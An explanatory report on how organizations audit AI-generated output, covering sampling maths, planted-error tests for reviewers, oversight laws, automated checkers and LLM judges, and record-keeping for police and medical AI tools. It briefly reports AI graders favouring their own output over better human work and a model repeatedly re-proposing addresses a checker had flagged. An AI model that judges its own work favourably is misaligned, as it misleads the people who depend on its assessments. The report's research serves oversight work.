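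Reading 100,000 outputs at three minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Medical notes may take longer. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would bring the total to 7,500 hours. Review can also reduce the time that AI saves. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with patients found that AI drafts sometimes added editing work.

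An organization that can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose a share p of all outputs contain an error. The chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain none is

P(no errors in sample) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

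p ≈ 3/n

A reader who finds no errors in 300 outputs can therefore rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs with no errors. This assumes the reader recognizes every error. If readers catch only a third of errors, as the physicians did with the patient messages, the sample has to be three times as large.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed if readers catch every error | Reading time at three minutes each | Clean outputs needed if readers catch a third |
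|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15 hours | 900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 hours | 9,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,500 hours | 90,000 |

The sample must also contain no errors, because a single error in 300 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Even if the true error rate were 0.5%, a sample of 300 would be error-free only 22% of the time, so an organization that wants to show its rate is below 1% usually has to read many more than 300.

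In the Davis pilot, physicians found no draft with bias of the highest severity among the 356 they assessed. By the formula, the rate could still have been as high as 0.84%, or about 64 of the 7,545 drafts. That limit assumes a random sample, but the physicians assessed the drafts from a couple of chosen days.

Sampling estimates how many errors there are, but it leaves the ones outside the sample in place. If 0.1% of 100,000 letters contain an error, 100 letters are faulty. A sample of 3,000 would include about three of them, and the other 97 or so would still go out unless somebody used those three to find the cause.

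### Why small samples miss rare faults

An error can be rare overall but happen every time for a small group of people. Suppose a note-taking program always records the wrong dose of an uncommon drug that one patient in a thousand takes. A random sample of 300 notes has a 74% chance of including none of those patients. An auditor could then correctly report an error rate below 1% while every patient on that drug had the wrong dose in their record. Colorado's faulty Medicaid rule for cancer patients was an error of this kind.

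A bigger random sample is an inefficient way to find such a fault. Drawing 30 notes from patients who take the drug would expose it quickly, but the auditor would have to suspect that drug or routinely sample every small group. There are many small groups, and with a language model it isn't obvious which ones matter. A fault might depend on a patient's accent or on two similar drug names coming up in one conversation.

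Errors may also cluster in particular clinics or weeks because of a bad microphone or a software update, which matters when an auditor collects outputs in batches. The formula under which three similar forecasters count as 1.2 independent ones also applies to notes from the same clinic. With 30 notes from each of ten clinics and a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same clinic, the 300 notes provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. Finding no errors in them would then rule out only error rates above roughly 4%. A sample taken before a software update also can't set a limit on the error rate after it.

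### Testing the reviewers

An organization that relies on people to catch AI errors can check whether they are reading the output. Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, sells American police a tool called Draft One that drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes two optional settings meant to make officers read the draft before they submit it.

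One setting inserts absurd sentences into the report and blocks it until the officer deletes them. In Axon's examples, a spy network consists of highly trained squirrels, and a game of rock-paper-scissors decides a suspect's fate. The other setting requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, which the department can set at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. A department can also have the software only warn officers who fall short. Axon's guide also covers keeping the original drafts, which are needed for any later comparison with the final report.

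The squirrels test only superficial attention, because an officer can spot them without thinking about what happened at the scene. A false statement that the driver agreed to a search looks like any other sentence in the report, and the officer will catch it only by comparing it with memory or the recording. Officers who know the setting is on may even start looking for jokes instead of mistakes.

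The number of words changed under a minimum-edit rule has little to do with whether the right ones changed. Moving or deleting words counts toward Axon's threshold, so an officer could reword 40% of a report and leave its one false sentence alone. An officer with an accurate draft would still have to change it and might introduce an error. At Davis, the median note had 9% of its words changed, so more than half the notes with editing data would have failed even a 10% rule, although physicians found no fault with most of the drafts they assessed.

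A department can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting realistic ones in a set of test reports. Suppose it plants 50 errors and reviewers find 20 of them, or 40%. If they also find 80 genuine errors, the likely total of genuine errors is 80 / 0.4 = 200, so they probably missed 120. Programmers have long used this method, known as error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in software.

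The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble genuine ones. If reviewers find all 50 because errors about squirrels are easy to spot, the formula gives a catch rate of 100% and implies that no genuine errors remain. But a realistic planted error that slipped through in a real police report could help convict somebody. These tests therefore belong in training exercises or on copies of old reports, where reviewers can more easily guess that they are being tested and take unusual care.

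### Laws that require human oversight

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main protection against a faulty system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize officials' discretion to overrule the software, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

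The first of Green's two objections is that most of the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. People defer to an algorithm's wrong advice and often overrule its good advice, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Explanations of how a system reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Governments typically adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

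The other objection is that having a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame to someone with little power over it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies that supplied the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the detective who relied on it.

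Green wrote before generative AI was in wide use, and most of the evidence concerns risk scores and other predictions. A judge who sees a score for a defendant's chance of rearrest has nothing to check it against, whereas a doctor can check a note against a consultation that ended ten minutes ago. The speech-recognition figures suggest this second kind of review can work well. The objection is stronger for uses of generative AI where the reviewer has no independent knowledge, such as a summary of a long file that nobody else has read. Green also accepts that better design could help, for example by having people record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

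Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Green discussed in draft form, goes further than most of the 41 policies. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

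Knowing about AI's faults is a weak safeguard, judging by the physicians in Pakistan, who had spent 20 hours learning about those faults and how to evaluate AI output. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its staff can catch the system's mistakes, and to win public approval, before using the system.

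## Can software check the output at the same volume?

Checking, like writing, has become cheap. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) describes a program that searches research papers for mistakes for less than $0.50 each. It could check 100,000 papers for under $50,000, while a person spending only three minutes on each would need 5,000 hours.

The value of such a check depends on what the program compares the output with. The following checks are listed from the strictest standard of truth to the loosest. A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic, a test compares a generated program's result with a known answer, and a citation checker searches for a record of the cited work. Other tools compare a statement with the source it cites, or rely only on another language model's assessment.

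### Proofs and tests

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs for a computer to check. The author states the theorem in Lean's notation, and every step of the proof must follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and then needs this step:

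2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts the step 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) because it follows from the distributive law, which Lean's library already proves. If the author wrote 2m + 2n = 2mn instead, Lean would reject the proof at that line because no rule justifies it. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete. Lean can also list every axiom a proof relies on, which shows whether the author assumed the hard part instead of proving it.

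Lean does this checking with a small conventional program that applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. The program rejects a false step even if every language model would classify it as correct.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports that the disproof passed the proof checker Lean. Readers can therefore be confident that the steps are valid without knowing how the model found the argument or how many attempts failed.

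People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. If somebody defined "even" so that every whole number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so they have far less to read.

Most software has no such proof, and programmers test it instead. They run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year would pass a test on every year from 1901 to 2099 but get 2100 wrong. A test using a cancer patient with an income above the invented limit would have exposed Colorado's faulty Medicaid rule, but somebody would have had to think of that case and know the right answer. If a language model writes both the program and the tests, the same misreading of the requirements can end up in both.

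### Looking up a citation

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* introduced urlhealth, an 83-line program that checks the web addresses an AI cites. It works as follows:

1. It contacts the website and requests the address.
2. If the site returns a page, urlhealth labels the address live.
3. If the site replies that no such page exists, urlhealth searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.
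4. If the archive has a copy, urlhealth labels the address dead, since the page once existed. If it has none, the label is "likely hallucinated".
5. After any other response, such as a timeout or a refusal, the label is "unknown".

The researchers gave this tool to three models that were answering 435 questions, and the models could replace any address it flagged.

| Model | Broken addresses without the tool | Broken addresses with the tool | Addresses labeled unknown |
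|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but when the researchers opened 600 of the unknown addresses with browser software, 11% were dead. If that rate holds for each model, another 1% to 2% of all addresses were broken, which is more than the tool confirmed.

The model also has to act on the warnings. In preliminary tests, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers weren't live.

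References to papers often have no web address, so a checker has to search for the title. The software used in the GhostCite study extracts each reference's title from the PDF, then searches an index of computer science papers, then Google Scholar, then the open web. It accepts the reference if it finds a title that is more than 90% the same, letter by letter.

This left people with only about one in 870 of the study's 2.2 million citations to examine. Even so, 71% of the flags were false alarms. Xu and colleagues found that 1,301 of the flagged citations were valid and another 490 pointed to websites and other nonacademic sources. The software wrongly flagged fewer than one citation in a thousand, but invalid citations were rarer still:

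share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)a)

If a checker wrongly flags more valid citations than there are invalid ones, most of its flags are wrong, even if it catches every invalid citation.

The researchers also reviewed 400 citations that the software had passed and found none invalid. By the 3/n rule for clean samples, the rate of invalid citations among those passed could still be as high as 0.75%, or about 16,000 missed citations. The real number is probably much smaller, because few invented titles come that close to a real one, but a sample of 400 is too small to show that.

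### Does the source support the claim?

A real reference may not support the sentence that cites it. Software can check this by fetching the source and having a language model compare it with the sentence. The study that split Google's AI Overviews into separate claims used this method, and human reviewers agreed with almost all of the model's judgments they examined.

Some tools are less accurate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites one, SemanticCite, that classifies support correctly 84% of the time. If it were equally accurate on supported and unsupported citations, and 5,000 out of 100,000 citations were unsupported, it would miss 800 of those and wrongly flag about 15,000 supported ones.

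This kind of check also requires access to the source, which may be behind a paywall, and it won't catch mistakes the model repeats from the source.

### Asking another model

Models have done badly when researchers asked them to judge references directly. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked about each one separately. Even with online search, the models' average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Baidu's ERNIE scored highest, at 56%. It rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

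An average that far below chance suggests the test was unusual in some way, since reversing every answer would have given 62%. The average is a poor guide to how often models misjudge ordinary references, but it is a good reason to check references with a database search instead of a model.

A panel of models isn't much better than one, because the models share many mistakes. Kohli gave nine model judges 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Identifying the best model requires some questions with known answers. Having the judges reason step by step before voting made their errors slightly more alike.

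When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Disagreement among the judges is still useful for deciding what people should review. The judges split on 681 of the 1,000 questions, and the majority was wrong on 37% of those. If an organization had sent every split vote to a person, people would have reviewed about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but they would have had to answer about two thirds of the questions. The study defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "mistakes" were on questions that people disagreed about too.

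In tests where half the claims were false, Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models both labelled true were false. They also propose a check that needs no answer key. For example, a program prompts a model to say whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. The check misses a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards, because its answers don't contradict each other.

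Models may also be biased toward their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. None met Epoch's standard for employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability didn't reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

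### Finding mistakes that people made

Language models are more useful when they point to a specific mistake that someone can confirm. Bianchi and colleagues built a system in which GPT-5 searches a paper for objective errors, such as a faulty derivation or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass discards likely false alarms.

The researchers ran the system on 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from three leading AI conferences and journals. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. They checked all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). To measure how much the system missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60%. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the average paper contains about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 real mistakes. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones,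 and because all 60 papers had at least one flag that the system had labeled potentially serious.

Most of the mistakes were minor. One paper, for example, gave the number of steps in a procedure as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But an error in a 2020 paper on optimal control invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. The software that read the PDFs caused some false alarms, in one case by dropping a square root sign.

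The system also proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct. It could repair about two thirds of the mistakes, but somebody had to pick out the 50 bad fixes.

Many of these papers predate the common use of language models. GPT-5 might well catch fewer than 60% of the errors in its own writing, since whatever caused an error could also cause the model to miss it.

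### Who fixes what the software finds?

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its models to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source programs and publishes a ledger of what it finds.

The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as it stood on November 2. By then Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them individually. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of vulnerabilities at 5,276, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. The ledger marked 217 of those (4%) as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the programs' maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193.

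The gap was also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that between September 8 and November 2, total findings rose by 11,813 and fixes by 15. At that pace, maintainers would need almost fifty years to fix the 4,866.

That projection is surely too pessimistic. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck itself counted 442 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Some of those companies are patching much faster than before. In an early update on the project, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as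 many patches as usual.

The shortage is therefore mostly of people. A large company can assign engineers to the extra repairs, while volunteers maintain many open-source programs in their spare time. Anthropic ran short of people too. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which shifts the work to them without reducing it.

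The 45 reports that curl received in one email came from this service. VulnCheck questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, citing curl's early decisions that 19 of the first 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. But most of the reports that curl rejected as vulnerabilities described ordinary bugs, so the true-positive rate depends heavily on whether such bugs count.

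### Which kinds of work can software check today?

Software can check work at almost any volume if people can define a correct result in advance in a form a computer can test. It can check formal mathematics, arithmetic, much of programming, and whether a cited paper, court case or web page exists. For example, courts and journals could use software to screen every reference list they receive and have people check only the flagged entries.

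Software can only partly check many of the documents people now write with AI. It can confirm that the cases in a legal brief exist and that the quotations match the rulings, but it is less reliable at assessing whether a ruling supports the lawyer's argument. It can compare a medical note with a recording of the consultation and flag a diabetes diagnosis that nobody mentioned, but it can't establish whether the doctor examined a swollen ankle without saying so. Omissions are harder still to catch, because the software has to determine which of the patient's statements belonged in the note.

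Automated checks are weakest where experts can recognize good work but can't write a test for it, as with a research plan or a recommendation to a client. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model can do this kind of work. On Epoch's own tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects, the leading models averaged 65% in October, and people had to grade the results.

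## Do the records show what the AI wrote and what a person changed?

They often don't. Anyone with the recording of a traffic stop can check whether the police report misquotes the driver. To find out whether the officer or the AI made the mistake, an auditor also needs the AI's draft, which some systems delete.

### What an auditor needs to reconstruct a case

Suppose a police report states that a driver agreed to a search, but the driver insists he refused. An AI drafted the report from the officer's body-camera audio, then the officer edited and signed it. An auditor would want six records:

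| Record | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Input, such as the recording and the officer's notes | Whether the driver agreed |
| Instruction to the model | Whether the wording of the request caused the error |
| Model version | Which other reports may contain the same fault |
| Raw output | Whether the error was already in the AI's draft |
| Edits | Who changed the draft, when, and whether the changes added or removed errors |
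| Name of the person who approved the report | Who is responsible for it and can answer questions about it |

If the record of edits is missing, the auditor can compare the AI's draft with the signed report to see which words changed, but not whether the officer or a supervisor changed them. Running the software again may not reproduce a missing draft, especially if the company has since replaced the model without renaming the product.

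Different people also need different records. The driver's lawyer mainly needs the recording, which may settle what the driver said. A police chief deciding whether to keep using the software needs the drafts, because the signed reports don't show how many of the AI's errors officers removed.

### Why Draft One's drafts disappeared

Axon's Draft One runs on a version of ChatGPT and uses only the audio from body-camera recordings. It leaves bracketed gaps for details it couldn't find in the audio. The officer fills these in, corrects the text and signs a statement that it is accurate. Many officers then paste the text into their department's own records system.

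In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that the AI's original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and that neither Axon nor the police department had a copy. If a suspect says "yeah" to show he is listening, the AI might treat it as a confession, and a reader of the final report couldn't tell whether the AI or the officer had made that mistake.

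Axon chose this design. One of its product managers said at a roundtable that the company didn't store original drafts because it didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every draft either. The comparison is partly fair, since departments never kept the sentences officers deleted. But those officers had written every sentence themselves and could testify about them, whereas an officer who uses Draft One may not remember which words came from the software.

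In a later article, EFF warned that an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could say "the AI wrote that", and nobody could easily disprove it. EFF gave no example of an officer doing so. An officer's signature is also weak evidence that they read the report carefully. Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass its safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

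EFF concluded that there was "no meaningful way to audit" the use of Draft One. This slightly overstates the problem, because an auditor could still count errors by comparing signed reports with any recordings the department had kept. But without the drafts, the auditor couldn't tell how many errors the software had made or what share of them officers had caught.

Finding out which reports to examine was also hard. Draft One's logs recorded when an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but EFF found no way to export a list of all AI-assisted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each report, so it was able to search for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

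Axon already had data on which police reports were AI-assisted. In August 2024, a Politico reporter asked the Frederick police for their AI-assisted reports. An Axon representative first told the department that there was no filter for them, then exported the data from the company's internal records.

### What changed after California's law

California's governor signed SB 524 on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 524*, police must name the AI program in the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any recordings used.

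The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. Its director, Kate Chatfield, said police narratives often "become the default truth" even when they contain errors (Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*).

The law doesn't require departments to record the model version, the instruction or the individual edits. Members of the State Assembly narrowed the audit-trail requirements before the bill passed, according to a California Legislature analysis, *SB 524* (2025). Departments must keep only the first draft. If an officer rejects that draft and asks for another, the department could comply without keeping the one the officer used. An auditor who compared the first draft with the final report might credit the officer with changes the AI made.

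Axon added a setting to Draft One that saves the original draft, as the officer sees it before making any changes, but doesn't save edited versions. It planned to release the setting in December 2025, about two months after the governor signed the law. The setting is available only to American police, and Axon's May 2026 guide says it is off by default so that departments can update their policies before the software starts storing drafts.

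If no law requires a department to keep drafts, it can therefore leave the setting off, and the drafts will disappear as before. Departments are still adopting the program. *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (Daily Press, 2026) describes its use in Michigan, where departments are short of staff.

The guide also describes better logs than those EFF examined. A department can now run a report on all its officers' use of Draft One. A log entry records the type of incident, the level of the charges and whether the officer made an arrest. Departments can block the program for certain incidents, and it is off by default for felonies and arrests. If an officer is blocked and then changes the incident type to get a draft, the log shows the change.

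Before Draft One writes anything, the officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store those notes, and the log shows only whether the officer provided any. In the case of the disputed search, if the saved draft says the driver agreed to it but nobody says so on the recording, the auditor still can't tell whether the officer supplied that detail or the AI invented it. A department can also let officers create drafts from notes alone, which leaves the auditor with the AI's draft but none of the material it came from.

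Departments can also lose drafts they meant to keep, because Axon lets them delete drafts automatically when they delete the recordings. Using this option would break California's rule if a department there deletes its recordings before its reports, and Axon advises against using it in such cases.

### Did the technology require the drafts to disappear?

The records do not show what the AI wrote and what a person changed. Storing Draft One's drafts costs very little, since even the longest are only about 800 words, and Axon added a way to store them soon after California required it. Axon already knew which reports its software had helped to write. The difference between Lafayette and Palm Beach County was whether the department put a standard sentence in each report.

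Because of how the technology works, a saved draft doesn't show why the model wrote a particular sentence. But that limit isn't why auditors couldn't tell the officer's words from the AI's.

AI can make part of an audit easier if the software is set to save its drafts. When an officer writes a report alone, there is usually no earlier version to compare with the final one. With a saved AI draft, a reviewer can see what the officer added or removed and compare both versions with the recording.

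### When nobody knows that someone used AI

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses police narratives written with AI's help, but this avoids the problem only if officers admit using it. Disclosure rules, which many scientific journals have adopted, also depend on people admitting they used AI.

He and Bu (2026), in *Academic Journals’ AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing*, reviewed the policies of 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had rules on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those required disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing.

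The share of papers disclosing AI use was growing, but it was still only 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimated from statistical signs of AI writing that about 40 papers used AI for every one that disclosed it, which would mean about 17% of papers used AI.

The 40-to-1 ratio is rough. The detection method estimates the amount of AI-written text across a group of papers but can't reliably identify which papers contain it. It may also count formulaic technical writing, or the style of people writing in a second language, as AI text. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, while a few journals collect them through cover letters or submission forms. Still, these problems would have to be enormous to account for a 40-to-1 gap.

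The journals' AI policies seem to have had little effect so far. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and they published two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use. That is close to the share we'd expect if policies didn't affect disclosure and every journal published the same number of papers. However, He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some may have done so too recently to affect the papers in the study.

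People disagree about why authors don't disclose AI use. He and Bu describe the behavior as cautious, and suggest that many authors don't understand the rules or fear that reviewers will think less of their work. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville calls nondisclosure "a lie" and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. Glynn also criticizes publishers for exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary. Some of the undisclosed use probably broke no rule because of these exemptions.

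Papers that disclose AI use are a poor sample of all the papers that used it. Authors who follow the disclosure rule are probably more careful in general, so their papers may contain fewer errors. An auditor can instead check every paper, as researchers did when they counted invented references. This finds the errors, but often can't show whether AI caused a particular one.

### Medical recordings that no longer exist

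Police departments normally keep body-camera footage as evidence, but some medical software deletes the recording of a consultation. In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that OpenAI's speech-recognition program Whisper sometimes made up whole sentences. Engineers and researchers told them that some of these mentioned imaginary medical treatments.

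Nabla sold hospitals a transcription tool built on Whisper. According to Futurism, people had used it for about seven million medical visits, and the tool deleted the original audio "for data safety reasons". If a doctor and patient later disagreed about a note, nobody could check it against the recording unless the clinic had kept its own copy.

Futurism also quotes the researcher Allison Koenecke, who found that Whisper invented different text when run again on the same file. An auditor could use a saved recording to find errors in a note, but running Whisper on it again might not reproduce the transcript the doctor received, so the clinic would have to save that transcript too.

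Two days after the original report, Nabla (2024) replied that it knew of Whisper's faults and had trained its own version on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. This training may well have made its transcripts more accurate, but it can't help anyone check a note after the audio is gone.

Since then, outside testers have also examined these tools using simulated consultations, like those in Ontario's audit. These tests show what kinds of errors a tool makes without anyone keeping a patient's recording, but they can't show what happened at a real appointment.

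Deleting recordings protects patients, because hackers can't steal files that no longer exist. A clinic could still estimate its error rate if it kept a random sample, with patients' consent, and deleted the rest. It could also keep every recording for a few weeks to give patients time to read their notes and object. Neither option would help a patient who discovered an error a year later.

### A log that is hard to alter

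Drafts and recordings aren't enough if nobody knows which version of a system was running, or if someone can change the records later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a model from training to everyday use.

They illustrate it with a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. In many companies, the relevant information is scattered across emails, configuration files and software logs. The proposed system would collect it as follows:

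1. Small pieces of software record events automatically, such as a new round of training, a change to the chatbot's instructions or the release of a new version.
2. Managers record their decisions in the same log, including who approved a release, for what purpose and under what conditions. They also record any exceptions to the bank's normal rules.
3. The system adds each event to the end of the log with the time and a code that links it to the previous event.
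4. Investigators search the log for the version, settings and approvals in force when the customer used the chatbot.

The code is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a piece of text. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different hash. Each new hash also depends on the one before it:

hashᵢ = SHA-256(eventᵢ, hashᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard method for computing hashes. If someone changes event 40, a program that recalculates the chain will find that the event's hash no longer matches.

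Someone who controls the whole file could still change event 40 and recompute every later hash, or remove the last ten events, and the chain would look valid. To prevent this, the bank needs signatures that the person can't forge, or an outside service that holds a dated copy of the latest hash. Ojewale and colleagues include both as optional additions.

Ojewale and colleagues have also built a small working version, which needs only minor changes to existing training software. Running it would probably cost more than setting it up, because a busy system can generate millions of records, and somebody has to store them, control who can read them and build tools to search them. They leave tests in real organizations to future research, so there is little evidence yet about how much their system would cost or whether auditors would find it useful.

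Privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful records may contain a patient's symptoms or a customer's debts. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal text as possible. For each exchange with a live model, their software stores hashes of the request and response, plus an optional short preview that it can hide by default.

But nobody can read the chatbot's answer from its hash. If the customer saved an exact copy, the hash could confirm that it was genuine. If nobody kept the text, the log would show which model the bank was running and who approved it, but not what the chatbot had told the customer. The bank would need to keep the full exchanges somewhere else, with stricter limits on access.

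Logs can also put employees' privacy at risk. A record of how much each doctor edits AI drafts could help a hospital find tools that need fixing, but the hospital could also use it to monitor the doctors. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want the system to also record who looks at the log. They caution that a log shows the order of events, not their cause. If complaints begin the day after an update, the update may have caused them, but investigators still have to test whether it did.

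### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require systems the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the systems, and monitor how they work in use. Article 19 requires the companies that provide these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use the systems.

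These articles don't explicitly require anyone to save an AI's first draft or a person's edits. Article 12 does require logs from remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, to include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Programmers took almost two years to fix Colorado's rule for cancer patients after a newspaper reported the problem. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the earliest ones long before the fix.

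The logging rules were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education, public services and law enforcement. For AI in products such as medical devices and aircraft equipment, the date is August 2, 2028. The Act covers only certain uses within these areas, so a program that just drafts police reports or medical notes may not qualify as high-risk.

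The European Union left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but gave the European Commission until August 2, 2027, to decide where product-safety laws already offer equivalent protection. In those cases, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not organizations' duty to keep logs under Article 26.

Many older systems may never have to comply. According to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. A company could start selling a hiring program in November 2027 and avoid the logging requirements as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

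## Is a language model harder to audit than a human decision-maker?

It depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can put the same case to a language model thousands of times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a person. But the company that runs the model can replace it at any time and usually keeps the training data secret.

### Why software can be easier to question

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Suppose a firm rejects a woman for a sales job and she sues. The manager who rejected her may lie about the reason or may not know it, since people make many choices automatically and come up with reasons afterward. Managers also decide quickly, spending an average of six seconds on each résumé in eye-tracking research the paper cites.

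If a program rejected a woman's application, an auditor can resubmit it with only her sex changed and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can also submit thousands of invented applications and compare the results for men and women.

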